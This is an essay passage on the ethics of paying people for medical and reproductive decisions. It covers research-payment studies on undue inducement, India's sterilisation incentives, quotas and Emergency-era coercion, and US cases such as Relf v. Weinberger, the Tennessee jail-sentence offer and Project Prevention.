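But a committee approves a study for a type of volunteer, and some volunteers won't fit that type. A trial that is safe for most people may be dangerous for someone with a heart condition, who might hide the condition to get the money. Al and colleagues cite evidence that payment motivates some people to lie about their eligibility, although one group of researchers found no sign that larger payments led to more lying. A study can also be medically reasonable and still conflict with what a particular volunteer cares about. The HHS committee therefore dropped the requirement of serious harm from its account, and objects to what happens to the desperate volunteer even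 if the study turns out to be good for him.

Emanuel's argument is much weaker where there is no independent review. The HHS committee says that offers of payment may be more worrying outside research, because there may be nobody to assess the activity or support the person's decision. In the insurer's case, a surgeon would check that the member was fit for the operation and might ask whether she was sure. But nobody would be responsible for deciding whether it was reasonable to offer thousands of people $3,000 for sterilisation.

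Even a conscientious committee would find that hard to decide. It could set a limit on surgical complications, but the main danger is that the member will later want a child. The operation could be a relief to one woman and a lasting loss to another, and the committee can't predict from the average result how it would affect a particular woman considering the offer.

### Paying patients to join real trials

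In *Effectiveness and ethics of incentives for research participation*, Halpern, Volpp and colleagues (2021) added an experiment on payment to each of two real trials that patients were deciding whether to join. One trial compared ways of helping people with major depression to stop smoking, and the other tested a programme to get hospital patients walking. The researchers randomly assigned each eligible patient to one of three payments for taking part.

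| Trial | Payment | Patients who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | $0 | 47 of 216 (21.8%) |
| Smoking | $200 | 78 of 217 (35.9%) |
| Smoking | $500 | 104 of 221 (47.1%) |
| Walking | $0 | 98 of 216 (45.4%) |
| Walking | $100 | 102 of 212 (48.1%) |
| Walking | $300 | 92 of 214 (43.0%) |

Money more than doubled enrolment in the smoking trial and made no clear difference in the walking trial.

To test for undue inducement, the researchers measured, on a ten-point scale, how risky each patient thought the study was. People who see more risk in a study should be less willing to join it. If money makes them disregard risk, this relationship should weaken as the payment rises, so that worried patients become almost as likely to enrol as unworried ones.

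An ordinary statistical test could miss such a change because the study was too small. Halpern and colleagues instead used a non-inferiority test, in which researchers assume the harmful effect exists and check whether the data can rule it out. They set the non-inferiority margin, the size of effect they were trying to rule out, in advance at an odds ratio of 2.0 for the interaction between payment and perceived risk.

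Ngo, Kim and Chiong (2021), in *Evidence for the Ethics of Incentivizing Clinical Trial Enrollment?*, worked out what that means. Suppose that, without payment, 40% of people who see little risk enrol, compared with 25% of those who see a high risk. The higher perceived risk halves the odds of enrolling, from 40:60 to 25:75. If payment brings enrolment to 40% in both groups, perceived risk no longer affects enrolment, and the odds ratio for the interaction is 2.0. This would barely count as undue inducement. But if 26% of those who see a high risk had enrolled without payment, the result would fall inside the margin and wouldn't count, even though payment had still made perceived risk irrelevant to enrolment.

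Ngo and colleagues are right that choosing the margin is partly an ethical judgement, and 2.0 looks generous. But a margin of 1.5 would have led to the same conclusion, because the upper confidence limits were 1.15 in the smoking trial and 0.99 in the walking trial.

They also object to the definition. Many ethicists worry that money changes how risky a study seems, but the main test measured how strongly perceived risk affected enrolment. If $500 made every patient rate the study as safer, the relationship between ratings and enrolment might stay the same. Halpern and colleagues checked for this and found that larger payments had no significant effect on perceived risk, understanding of the trial, or how long patients spent reading about the risks. These secondary results make it less likely that payment blinds patients to risk, but they don't exclude small effects as firmly as the main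 test does.

The walking trial is weaker evidence than the smoking trial. Offering payment didn't lead more patients to join, so the trial reveals little about how people think when money does affect their decision.

Halpern told The Hospitalist that the findings should "put to rest any lingering concerns about offering moderate incentives in low-risk trials". That seems mostly fair for the amounts and risks he tested. His co-author Hitsman told Medical Xpress (2021) that payment might affect people differently when they are considering something riskier, such as cancer treatment. The insurer is offering six times the largest payment in either trial, for something the member may not be able to reverse.

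A large sum might even make her more suspicious. Hoffart and Scheibehenne note in *Pill or bill?* (2019) that people in earlier studies tended to associate higher rewards with higher risks. For example, someone offered $3,000 for an afternoon's work might naturally wonder what is wrong with it.

### Who takes the money

The Belmont Report warned researchers against choosing poor or institutionalised people just because they are easy to find or manipulate. A large payment could have a similar result without anybody intending it, because someone who can't pay the rent may have a lower reservation price (the smallest payment they would accept) than someone with savings.

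Halpern and colleagues found no evidence in either trial that payment had a disproportionate effect on patients with lower incomes, and the upper confidence limits of 1.21 and 1.26 were again well under 2.0. Al and colleagues cite two other studies of patients with similar results. In one, larger payments affected wealthier people's willingness to join a hypothetical trial more than poorer people's. In the other, which covered five real trials, a £100 incentive worked best on people with middle incomes.

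Patients may join a trial partly for the treatment, but healthy volunteers mostly take part for money. Al and colleagues report that healthy people who volunteer regularly come mainly from economically disadvantaged groups. There is little evidence on whether higher pay would attract richer volunteers or just more poor ones. The insurer's member is in some ways closer to the healthy volunteers, because she isn't ill and the money may be her main reason to agree.

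Benson, Patel and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Halpern's two trials by race, sex, education and age in *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials*. They found that payment was associated with smaller gaps in enrolment between Black and White patients. They regard this as a benefit because trials should include the kinds of people who will later use the treatment, and payment may help with barriers that are more common among Black participants.

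That reasoning assumes that taking part benefits the people who join, or at least people like them. If the insurer's $3,000 led more Black members to be sterilised, few people would see their increased representation as a good thing.

### The insect experiments

Sandro Ambuehl, an economist at the University of Zurich, studied undue inducement by paying people to eat insects. He ran two experiments, with 671 and 406 participants, and published the results in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Market Designer's *Does high pay equal "undue inducement"?* (2024) reproduces his main conclusions. According to econlife's *The Impact of Monetary Incentives on Decisions*, he offered people in the insect experiment between $3 and $30 and let them choose a video to watch before they decided. Those offered more were more likely to choose a video that encouraged them to eat the insects.

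This looks like self-deception, and Ambuehl at first interpreted some of his evidence that way. The abstract of an early draft, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Incentives change how we think* (2015), reports that higher pay made people more optimistic about the same information, which wouldn't happen if they were rational. The published paper instead proves that people can look for encouragement and still be rational in the Bayesian sense, meaning that they adjust their beliefs correctly to the evidence.

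The size of the reward may affect which mistake a person most wants to avoid. Someone promised $3 loses little by refusing, so she mainly wants to avoid eating crickets she hates. Someone promised $30 has more to lose by refusing a snack she could have tolerated, so a video that makes the best possible case for crickets is useful to her. If she still feels sick after watching it, she can turn the money down with confidence. A disgusting video would put almost anyone off, so she would learn less from her own reaction to it.

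The reasoning works only if she remembers that the video was one-sided and allows for that. She also chose the video herself, whereas the insurer's member may get both the $3,000 and the medical facts from the same assistant.

In *An Offer You Can't Refuse?*, Ambuehl (2017) looked at the quality of people's decisions instead of how they searched for information, since careful and careless people might search in the same way. He tested whether a cap on payment, which allows a transaction at a low price but forbids it at a high one, could be justified by any weighting of harm to people who choose badly against benefit to people who choose well. Someone who gives harm enormous weight may want to ban the transaction at any price, while someone who gives it very little may want to allow it at any price. A cap makes sense only if some weighting favours the transaction at low payments and opposes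 it at high ones, and Ambuehl found no weighting that did so in his data.

A substantial minority of participants made bad decisions, but higher pay didn't make matters worse in a way that would support a cap on payment. Ambuehl recommends similar experiments outside the laboratory. Unless their results are drastically different, he thinks governments should reconsider payment limits based on fears of undue inducement.

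People can't fully imagine beforehand how unpleasant it is to eat an insect, which matters for the experiment. But it is over in a minute, and they know almost immediately whether it was worth $30, whereas someone who undergoes sterilisation may not find out for ten years whether it was worth it.

### Why higher pay attracts people who understand less

Higher pay can reduce understanding among those who accept an offer, even if it makes nobody irrational. In *Who Opts In?*, Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart (2022) offered people €2, €6 or €10 to accept a gamble in which they were equally likely to lose nothing or €12. Before deciding, people could study a list of 60 solved addition problems. If they would lose nothing, 35 of the answers were right and 25 were wrong. If they would lose €12, 25 were right and 35 were wrong. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to check enough sums could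 find out whether they would lose money.

The larger the payment, the less sure a sensible person needs to be that a gamble is good before she accepts it. With €2, she gains €2 from a good gamble and loses €10 on a bad one, so she should accept only if she is at least 83% sure it is good. With €6 she needs to be 50% sure, and with €10 only 17%. A larger payment therefore lets her check less before saying yes, but she needs stronger evidence to say no.

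This matters most when checking is difficult. When the list had 25 sums, raising the payment from €2 to €10 increased participation by just under 15 percentage points. When it had 100 sums, the same raise increased participation by more than 45 points. People who can easily find out whether a gamble is good will mostly act on what they find. If finding out takes too much effort, they remain unsure and are more likely to decide based on the money.

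As the payment rose, people who found the checking harder also made up a larger share of those who accepted. People with the lowest scores on the researchers' cognitive tasks were 7.8 percentage points more likely than those with the highest scores to be disappointed by the result of accepting, and 8.8 points more likely to refuse a gamble they should have taken. In a version where people couldn't choose how much to find out, raising the payment no longer changed the mix of people who accepted.

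In this explanation, higher pay produces a group of participants who, on average, know less about what they have agreed to, even if no one is blind to risk and each person decides reasonably how much effort to make. Ambuehl and colleagues remark that many economists wouldn't mind this, because they don't accept the principle of informed consent. For anyone who does, the conflict gets worse as the payment rises and the decision becomes harder to understand.

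Sterilisation is very hard to judge beforehand, so the experiment suggests that $3,000 would most influence the members who found the question hardest to think through. Clearer information might reduce the effect, as a shorter list of sums did in the experiment, but only for the parts of the decision that information can settle.

### Acting against one's own values

There is less experimental evidence about people who understand an offer, strongly dislike it, and accept anyway. *Ethics in Human Subjects Research* (2004), a paper in the *Journal of Medicine and Philosophy*, treats undue influence as a corruption of judgement rather than a kind of coercion. It concludes that most research incentives are harmless, but that they become a problem when the volunteer depends on the researcher, when the study is degrading or especially risky, or when only a large payment can overcome a strong aversion,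 particularly one based on principle.

If the member merely dislikes hospitals, $3,000 may be a fair price for putting up with one, but if she objects to sterilisation on principle, the insurer is paying her to act against her conscience. She also depends on the insurer for her health cover, which makes the offer more troubling even if the insurer would never threaten to withdraw that cover.

Al and colleagues go further and argue that an irresistible payment undermines voluntariness even when the risks are small. Their example is a person who deeply distrusts the researchers but can't bring himself to refuse the money. They accept that people often do things reluctantly for pay. Their test is whether he would feel alienated from his decision if he reflected on how he made it, as though somebody else had imposed it on him.

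The HHS committee disagrees. It describes a careful volunteer who would rather not join a study but understands it and has decided that it is her best way to earn money. The committee counts her choice as voluntary. A difficulty for Al and colleagues is that someone who finds an offer irresistible may be hard to distinguish from someone who finds it very good. They suggest checking whether larger payments lead more people to regret joining a trial or to drop out, but admit that evidence is lacking. Measuring regret and dropout would not help someone who had already been sterilised.

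### The case for and against caps

Al and colleagues favour a provisional limit of €100 on incentives, on top of any reimbursement and compensation. They accept that the evidence doesn't support the fear that incentives blind people to risk, so they argue from voluntariness and the danger of shifting burdens to the poor. They add that even £5 may improve recruitment. They answer the objection that low pay exploits volunteers by saying that fair pay is a matter of compensation, and that nobody has a right to an incentive.

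Other supporters of limits worry more about judgement. The bioethicist Christine Grady wrote that large sums meant simply to entice people can "distort judgment and push people toward deception". *Compensation for cures* argues for paying a premium to volunteers in studies that deliberately infect them. It replies that if people understand the risks, an ethics committee doesn't know their lives well enough to judge better than they can what the money is worth to them.

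A low cap on payment can also fail to protect the people it is meant for. The HHS committee observes that poor volunteers may still enrol for a small payment when richer ones won't, so the same poor people take part for less money. The committee prefers that researchers explain studies better and give volunteers more time to think. It also warns review committees not to object to the payment when their real concern is the study itself.

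The timing of a payment may matter as much as its size. US guidance recommends paying research volunteers in stages, so that those who leave early keep what they have earned. In Largent's survey, 84% of respondents worried that a bonus for finishing a study might compromise the right to withdraw. The HHS committee would allow such bonuses if volunteers also get fair compensation along the way, and suggests limiting the bonuses when the research is especially risky. The insurer's offer is entirely a completion bonus, so the member loses all $3,000 if she changes her mind on the morning of the operation.

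For ordinary low-risk research, the case against strict caps on payment seems stronger. Two trials with real patients found no sign that payments of up to $500 made people careless about risk, and an ethics committee had already examined what the patients were agreeing to. Neither reason applies well to the insurer's offer, but that doesn't show that a cap is the right answer there. A limit of €100 would make the offer easier for most members to refuse, but those who still accepted might be the ones who needed money most. And if it is wrong in itself to pay people to give up their fertility, a smaller payment would be wrong too.

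## How did paid family planning in India turn into forced sterilisation?

Indian governments had been paying people to be sterilised for almost twenty years when officials began forcing sterilisation on a mass scale in 1976. As late as 1972, *Family Planning Programme*, a report by the Estimates Committee of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, described the programme as "without any force, compulsion or coercion". Quotas for officials and a suspension of civil liberties came after the payments began, and either could have done more than the payments to bring about the forced sterilisations.

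### Payments and vasectomy camps

India started the world's first state programme to limit population growth in the early 1950s. Few people came to its clinics, and officials soon decided that sterilisation was the only lasting solution. Tamil Nadu began paying people to be sterilised in 1958, and other states followed. In 1966 the central government set aside a fifth of the family-planning budget for payments, which local managers could divide between the people who had the operation and the canvassers who recruited them.

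*India's Population Policy* (Gulhati, 1977), a World Bank working paper, reports that by 1968 a man received 10 to 30 rupees for a vasectomy, depending on the state. The official purpose was to compensate him for lost wages and inconvenience. Vasectomy camps followed, where surgeons operated on large numbers of men in a few weeks. Gandotra, in *Mass Vasectomy Camp*, dates the first large trial to November 1970, in the Ernakulam district of Kerala. A later article in The Hindu praises a month-long camp there for 64,000 safe vasectomies "in a festive atmosphere".

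The first Ernakulam camp paid 86 rupees and the second 114. In a 1970 survey, the poorest group of families had incomes below 100 rupees a month. For a family with an income just under that, the older payments were worth three to nine days' income, and the second Ernakulam payment more than a month's. Gulhati thought nobody could realistically call such sums compensation.

A man who stayed away from the camp lost only the payment, so this was still an offer, though it appealed mainly to people in need. *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (Pelras and Renk, 2022) summarises the work of the historian Marika Vicziany, who found that most of the men who had vasectomies were poor and illiterate. The number of operations rose when payments were large or harvests were bad, and fell when the central government, short of money, cut the payments between 1973 and 1975.

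| Year (April to March) | Recorded sterilisations |
|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 887,368 |
| 1967–68 | 1,839,811 |
| 1968–69 | 1,664,817 |
| 1969–70 | 1,422,118 |
| 1970–71 | 1,319,589 |
| 1971–72 | 2,187,336 |
| 1972–73 | 3,121,856 |
| 1973–74 | 942,402 |
| 1974–75 | 1,353,859 |
| 1975–76 | 2,624,755 |
| 1976–77 | 8,132,209 |

The drop of about 70% in 1973–74 suggests that many men had come for the money, but a smaller budget may also have meant fewer camps, so the loss of cash may not explain the whole drop.

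### Quotas for officials

The central government began setting annual sterilisation targets for each state in 1966–67, while it was expanding the payments. States divided their targets among districts, which divided theirs among health centres, which in turn gave each worker a target. These targets had little to do with how many people in a village wanted the operation.

Sterilisation targets could also rise after a failure. For 1972–73 the health ministry based its targets on the results of the country's 50 best districts, on the theory that the others could match them. It then decided to raise the target to 10 per 1,000 people, partly to make up for earlier shortfalls, according to the Lok Sabha Estimates Committee's *Thirty-Third Report* (1973). In a country of about 550 million people, that meant some 5.5 million operations. Surgeons performed a record 3.1 million.

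Well before the Emergency, managers punished some workers who missed their quotas by withholding their salaries, threatening them with dismissal or sacking them, according to a 1974 study cited by Gulhati. Workers responded by telling villagers how and where to get contraceptives but not about the side effects. They also recruited people whose operations would count towards the quota without preventing many births. In seven districts of Uttar Pradesh in 1968–69, 62% of the men who had vasectomies had a wife aged 38 or over, at least five children, or both. Some records were false. In one district, official figures for 1966 listed 14% of the men as over 50, but a researcher who checked found that 49% were.

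Under a quota, the person making the offer can be penalised when people refuse. Suppose a health worker must find ten men for vasectomies this month and can pay each of them 100 rupees. Six agree, but the other four wouldn't do it for less than 300. Without a quota, the worker could just report six operations, but under the quota, the worker may lose a month's salary. The worker can't raise the payment, but may be able to make refusing worse for the men. If a colleague who approves farm loans tells the four men that they will get no loan without a vasectomy, some of them will probably agree, at no extra cost to the programme.

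Gulhati reports that revenue officers, and staff who controlled credit and farm supplies, became more prominent in recruiting people for sterilisation because they had more leverage over villagers than family-planning workers did. The insurer's managers would be similarly tempted to use their control over a member's health cover if their bonuses depended on the number of sterilisations.

At this stage most of the formal pressure was on staff. A villager who refused usually lost only the payment, unless the person asking also controlled something the villager needed. If the villager was entitled to that thing, the request had already become a threat to withhold it.

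### The Emergency

Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency in June 1975, soon after a court found her guilty of electoral malpractice. Her government censored the press and jailed about 140,000 people without trial over the next 21 months. The sterilisation programme didn't change much at first. In 1975–76 the states reported 2.62 million operations against a target of 2.49 million.

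The big change was the National Population Policy of April 1976, which raised sterilisation payments to 150 rupees for people with two or fewer living children, 100 for those with three, and 70 for those with four or more. It also made 8% of central aid to the states depend on their family-planning results, and allowed states to pass laws making sterilisation compulsory. Maharashtra's legislature passed one in August, but it never received the president's assent, and other states waited to see what would happen to it. Officials instead mostly used powers they already had.

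The pressure started at the top. Sanjay Gandhi, the prime minister's son, held no government post but toured the districts demanding results. Chief ministers, who head the state governments, risked losing their positions if they didn't cooperate. Pelras and Renk describe weekly targets for public servants, who could lose their pay or jobs for missing them. Some states gave targets to teachers, tax collectors and police officers. Singh and Vincent (2026), in *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence*, add that state governments could withhold teachers' pay and promotions until they filled their quotas or were sterilised themselves.

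Public employees could therefore be under pressure both to recruit others and to be sterilised themselves. The historian Gemma Scott, drawing on the work of the anthropologist Emma Tarlo, quotes a Delhi street sweeper who learned when he arrived at work that he could keep his job only if he agreed to the operation. "I didn't have time to think," he said. He consented so that he could support his family. By then officials cared more about the operation than about whether a couple was likely to have another child. Scott's *Gender and Power* reports an order from the state of Haryana that refused to exempt government employees merely because they used condoms or their wives had a contraceptive coil.

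For everyone else, refusal could mean going without things that only the government supplied. In August 1976 a minister told parliament that people who had too many children or refused sterilisation might lose "privileges and concessions" such as maternity leave, loans, land, free medical treatment and help with school costs. Officials also denied people ration cards, and demanded sterilisation certificates from those who wanted housing or irrigation. The state was an employer, lender and landlord, and it issued permits, so few people could avoid dealing with it. Gulhati observed that the distinction between conditions and coercion made little practical difference when citizens could rarely challenge an official in court.

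Most of these proposals were plainly threats. Sweepers had a right to their wages and families had a right to their rations, and the cash payment didn't change that. Some cases were less clear. *Breaking the Cycle*, an article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund site, describes ticket inspectors who suddenly began heavily fining train passengers without tickets but let them off if they agreed to sterilisation. Fare dodgers have no right to escape a fine, so on a moral baseline this may have been an offer. But passengers used to travelling free would have experienced it as a threat, and the inspectors were offering to waive fines they had only just begun to impose.

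In the worst cases officials used physical force. About 800 people in Uttawar, a village in Haryana, had refused to cooperate with the programme. Officials cut off the village's electricity and invented firearms charges to justify a raid. On 6 December 1976 police raided the village with rifles and tear gas and sent 180 villagers to family-planning centres for vasectomies. One man pleaded that he had only one child, a daughter. The doctor at first refused to operate, but gave in under police pressure. Scott takes this account from the Shah Commission, which concluded that officials had planned the raid because the village wouldn't submit. Another doctor told the commission that officials anxious to fill quotas "habitually brushed aside objections raised by doctors".

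### How many people did officials coerce?

Indira Gandhi called an election in January 1977, stopped the sterilisation drive and lost. The new government appointed a retired chief justice, J. C. Shah, to investigate abuses during the Emergency. *Data on Sterilization* (2025), which the Ministry of Home Affairs gave to parliament, takes its state figures mainly from his commission. Those figures total 8.13 million sterilisations for 1976–77, nearly twice the target of 4.26 million. Other accounts give 8.3 million, of which 6.2 million were vasectomies. The commission's figure for one state stops at the end of February, which may explain part of the difference.

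Officials had strong reasons to exaggerate the number of sterilisations, and some had falsified records in the 1960s. Gulhati, writing just after the campaign, wasn't sure that the full reported increase had taken place. Singh and Vincent think over-reporting was limited, and show that a separately published set of district figures closely matches the health ministry's records. This makes copying errors less likely, but both sets could contain the same inflated reports from local officials. Eight million is best read as the number that officials recorded. A large increase almost certainly happened, because so many victims, doctors and officials described it.

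It is much harder to say how many operations were forced. In 2025 an MP asked the government whether its records distinguish voluntary from coerced sterilisations. The ministry's answer gave no such breakdown, but it reported 548 complaints about the sterilisation of unmarried people and 1,774 deaths linked to the operation. Pelras and Renk list 9,566 complaints of compulsion and more than 110,000 reports involving people who were ineligible because they were unmarried, over 55, or had fewer than two children. These figures don't give a total for forced operations. Many people who gave in to save a job or a ration card may never have complained, and some of the eight million presumably wanted the operation or the money.

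### Fewer vaccinations and more violence

People who feared sterilisation began to avoid hospitals, schools and government offices. To test whether this affected children's health, Pelras and Renk measured how far each state had exceeded its target in 1976–77. They then used a 1982 survey of rural families to compare children born before and after the campaign, first within the same family and then within the same village.

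In a state that had performed twice its target number of sterilisations, children born afterwards were about 14 percentage points less likely to have received any vaccine than they would have been in a state that had just met its target. In the sample, 75% of children had received at least one. For the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, the fall was about 7 points, roughly a third of the average rate. The result for any vaccine is fairly solid, but the one for the combined vaccine is less certain, because the analysis compared only 16 states and the difference within families could easily have arisen by chance. The published version (2023) used district figures and again found a substantial fall in vaccination.

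Pelras and Renk think that parents stopped trusting health services. They didn't measure trust directly, but they found no larger decline in clinics or staff in the states with the most coercion. The effect may have lasted for decades. Sur's *Why is the Vaccination Rate Low in India?* estimates that average exposure to the campaign lowered the share of children with all recommended vaccines by about 8 percentage points in a 2015–16 survey. The estimate assumes that a state's distance from Delhi affects vaccination today only through the campaign, which is difficult to prove.

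Singh and Vincent compared crime in 199 districts before and after 1976, using data from 1972 to 2013. In districts where sterilisation had grown most during the campaign, the annual murder rate rose by 8 per million people more than in the other districts, which is about 17% of the average rate. Reported rapes rose by 7 per million more, or about 33%. Property crime didn't show a comparable increase.

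The result for murder is more reliable than the result for rape, because reported rapes also depend on how willing women are to go to the police. Only four years of crime data predate the campaign, so it is hard to rule out that crime trends already differed between districts. Most of the people police arrested in later decades were too young to have had vasectomies in 1976. Singh and Vincent suggest that humiliation and trauma changed attitudes to women and passed from one generation to the next. Surveys in the same districts found lower life satisfaction among men and greater acceptance of domestic violence, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

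They found no evidence that the campaign reduced fertility, which had been its purpose.

### From men to women

The government that took power in 1977 rejected compulsion and renamed the programme "family welfare". Family planning had become politically dangerous, especially when it involved men, and officials turned increasingly to sterilising women, which is a more invasive operation than a vasectomy. In 1988, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee still called sterilisation the "main plank" of the government's strategy. The central target system formally ended in 1996, but targets survived under the name "expected levels of achievement".

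In November 2014 a surgeon operated on 83 women in about five hours at a camp in an abandoned hospital in Chhattisgarh. More than a dozen died. Witnesses said he had only briefly dipped his instruments in disinfectant between patients. He blamed bad medicines the women took afterwards. A Financial Times article in Gulf News reports that health workers earned a fee for each woman they recruited. The government was about to raise the payment for women in some states from 600 to 1,400 rupees.

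A woman who refused would lose the payment, but the article doesn't describe anyone threatening her wages or rations. She could still have very few alternatives. Of the estimated 4.6 million Indian women who were sterilised in 2013, about 77% had never used another form of contraception, and in many rural areas little else was available. Poonam Muttreja, head of the Population Foundation of India, said women "don't have options, so they end up getting sterilised". Her organisation and three others investigated the deaths. According to the Deccan Herald, she criticised India's failure to abolish targets and incentives at the launch of their report. SLIC's *Mistreatment and Coercion Unethical Sterilization in India* (2018) lists the camps, the targets and the lack of informed consent among the violations it found across the country.

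### Did the payments cause the coercion?

The payments can reasonably be criticised because they let officials buy sterilisation from poor people and created a class of canvassers who earned money from each operation. When the government cut the payments in 1973, the number of volunteers collapsed but the targets remained. The target for 1975–76 was almost twice the number of operations in the previous year. Officials who had come to rely on cash then had a reason to look for other kinds of pressure. A framework from the Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive health, lists targets and financial incentives among practices that are either violations or warning signs of coercion.

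Payments alone don't explain the events of 1976 well, because they had existed since 1958. The new rate of 150 rupees was only moderately higher than the 114 paid at Ernakulam, and parents of four or more children got less than men had received there. Gulhati thought the new incentives couldn't have worked so quickly, and attributed the increase in sterilisations to administrative pressure.

The differences between states are stronger evidence. Kerala, where the big payments began, narrowly missed its 1976–77 target. Haryana, which borders Delhi, reported 222,000 operations against a target of 52,000. The researcher Davidson Gwatkin found that a state's distance from Delhi, which had previously made no difference, could account for two-thirds of the variation in results between states that year. Sur uses this finding to measure Sanjay Gandhi's influence. States near Delhi may have differed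 in other ways, but most of those differences would have predated 1976.

Quotas had also existed for a decade without producing millions of forced operations, though even then they led to falsified records, poor information and some intimidation. Emergency powers alone weren't enough either, because the states barely exceeded their targets in the Emergency's first year. The mass coercion began when political leaders demanded far more operations from officials who could take away people's livelihoods and whom neither courts nor newspapers could restrain.

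India's experience is therefore stronger evidence against quotas than against payments. But we can't conclude from it that payments would be safe without quotas, because the central government expanded the two together. The danger continued after the Emergency. According to Pelras and Renk, Indian officials issued an order in 2020 that allowed them to suspend health workers' pay for missing sterilisation targets, then withdrew it after critics compared it to the 1970s.

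## Which other payments and penalties over reproduction and health were judged coercive?

In the early 1970s, when Indian officials still relied mostly on cash to encourage sterilisation, some doctors and officials in the United States got poor people to accept it by threatening their welfare benefits, without needing emergency powers. Other programmes in the US, Britain and China have since used payments and penalties to influence births or health. These often used much less force than India did, and people have disagreed more about whether they were coercive.

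These programmes can be compared by what they offered, what people lost by refusing, who controlled people's other options, and who judged the programme. Who judged it matters because a court may strike down a programme without deciding whether anyone was coerced, and some of the most heavily criticised programmes have never been before a court.

### Threats to welfare benefits

In 1973 a federally funded clinic in Montgomery, Alabama, arranged the sterilisation of two Black sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, who were 14 and 12. Their mother, who couldn't read, signed a form with an "X", expecting her daughters to get contraceptive injections, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Sterilization Abuse*. The centre's lawyers represented the family. A third sister, Katie, locked herself in her room when someone tried to sterilise her too.

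In the resulting case, *Relf v. Weinberger* (1974), Judge Gerhard Gesell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that an "indefinite number" of poor people had agreed to sterilisation under threat of losing their benefits. Federal programmes were paying for the sterilisation of 100,000 to 150,000 people on low incomes every year, but that figure includes people who wanted the operation, and nobody knows how many were threatened. The most frequent targets seem to have been women giving birth on Medicaid, the public health insurance for poor people. For example, Mrs Waters's doctor refused to treat her unless she agreed to have her tubes tied after the birth.

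Her case easily meets Wertheimer's two conditions for coercion that undermines consent. She was entitled to care, and a woman about to give birth can't reasonably look for another doctor.

Congress had already made it illegal to threaten people's benefits in this way, but the law did little for patients who didn't know about it. The government's new consent form said that a patient could change her mind without losing benefits, but Gesell pointed out that somebody could still use the threat to get her signature. He ordered staff to tell patients aloud, before asking for consent, that they couldn't lose any federal benefits by refusing sterilisation. The same promise had to appear prominently at the top of the form. He also barred the use of federal family-planning money to sterilise minors or people legally incapable of consenting, and stricter federal consent rules followed.

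Gesell wrote that even a fully informed person can't decide voluntarily if doctors or officials have coerced her, yet his remedy for competent adults was information. That makes sense when the threat is a bluff, because a woman who knows that her doctor can't stop her welfare payments can ignore him when he says he will. Information would have helped Mrs Waters much less, because her doctor could refuse to treat her.

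### Thirty days off a jail sentence

In May 2017 Sam Benningfield, a judge in White County, Tennessee, offered jail inmates 30 days off their sentences if they agreed to a free vasectomy or, for women, a free contraceptive implant that works for up to three years. *Judge offers shorter sentences for offenders who get vasectomies or contraceptive implants*, in the ABA Journal, reports that 32 women soon had implants and 38 men were waiting for vasectomies. Inmates could also earn two days off for completing a course on the dangers of having children while using drugs.

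The judge stopped enrolment in July after national criticism. According to Lexipol's *Court Slams Sentence-Severing Upon Surgical Snipping* (2019), he then gave the credit to everyone who had signed up, whether or not they had had the procedure. In 2018 the state banned courts from basing sentences on a defendant's willingness to be sterilised.

Three men who hadn't had vasectomies sued. A lower court dismissed their case, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, in *Sullivan v. Benningfield* (2019), revived it by two votes to one. As Courthouse News reported, Chief Judge Guy Cole wrote that making inmates give up a fundamental right in exchange for a government benefit "impermissibly burdens that right". He also accepted that the men could claim sex discrimination. A doctor can remove an implant, so women were giving up less than men for the same 30 days.

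The third judge on the Sixth Circuit panel, Richard Suhrheinrich, replied that nobody had suffered an injury, because the men had served their original sentences and everyone had received the same offer. He compared the offer to plea bargaining, in which defendants give up their right to a jury trial for a lighter sentence. Nozick and Wertheimer would also call this an offer, because the inmates neither expected an early release nor had a right to one.

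The plea-bargaining comparison is a serious problem for the view that the state may never reward people for waiving a right. But a defendant who takes a plea bargain gives up a trial, which is at least part of deciding the punishment, and an inmate's ability to have children has no role in that decision.

Cole's argument follows the American legal doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, under which the government may not trade a benefit for a constitutional right, even if it is free to withhold the benefit. The argument doesn't require that anyone was coerced, which explains how men who had resisted the offer could sue over it. The doctrine restricts governments, so a charity or a private insurer could make a similar offer without breaking it.

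Adams, in *Voluntary Sterilization of Inmates for Reduced Prison Sentences*, separately questions whether anyone can consent freely in a place as coercive as a prison. The baseline sentence is also hard to trust, because a judge who knows that a 30-day credit is available could make sentences 30 days longer. There is no evidence that Benningfield did so, but an inmate would have had no way to check.

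The appeals court decided only that the men could bring their case. The two sides settled a few weeks later, so it never ruled on the programme. The *Consent Decree and Final Order* (2019) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee permanently barred Benningfield from basing any sentence on whether someone agrees to be sterilised. It also credited the plaintiffs with the missing 30 days when they applied to clear their records. The plaintiffs' lawyers had to donate their $20,000 in fees, less costs, to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and the Tuskegee History Center.

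### $300 from a charity

Project Prevention is an American charity that pays $300 to people addicted to drugs or alcohol if they are sterilised or use long-acting contraception, such as an implant or a coil. Barbara Harris founded it in California in 1997, after adopting four children from the same drug-addicted mother. She turned to payments after campaigning unsuccessfully for a law that would have made long-term contraception compulsory for women who gave birth to drug-exposed babies.

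The charity has paid several thousand people, most of them women. It originally offered more for sterilisation than for temporary contraception, but switched to a flat rate after criticism. In 2010 it paid a British man £200 to have a vasectomy, then stopped offering sterilisation in Britain after an outcry.

Someone who turns the charity down loses only the $300. The charity doesn't control their treatment, benefits or freedom. On Wertheimer's account this is plainly an offer, and no court has ruled that it is coercive. Harris argues that her clients choose freely, while a child exposed to drugs for months before birth has no choice. Some clients probably wanted contraception anyway and were glad of the cash.

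Critics have called the payments a bribe and compared them to eugenics. Lynn Paltrow, founder of National Advocates for Pregnant Women, which defends pregnant women facing prosecution, has argued that the programme stigmatises drug users and distracts from their lack of treatment. Others say someone desperate for drugs can't weigh $300 against her fertility.

That last objection is too broad if it covers every payment to an addicted person. Many clinics give drug users vouchers or prizes for clean urine tests, a treatment called contingency management, and few people think the patients are incapable of agreeing to it. A patient who regrets accepting a voucher has lost very little, but a woman who accepts sterilisation during the worst year of her addiction may be sober five years later and want a child. The objection is therefore strong against paying a woman to be sterilised and much weaker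 against paying her to get a contraceptive implant that she can have removed easily and free of charge.

### How large a penalty can a voluntary health test carry?

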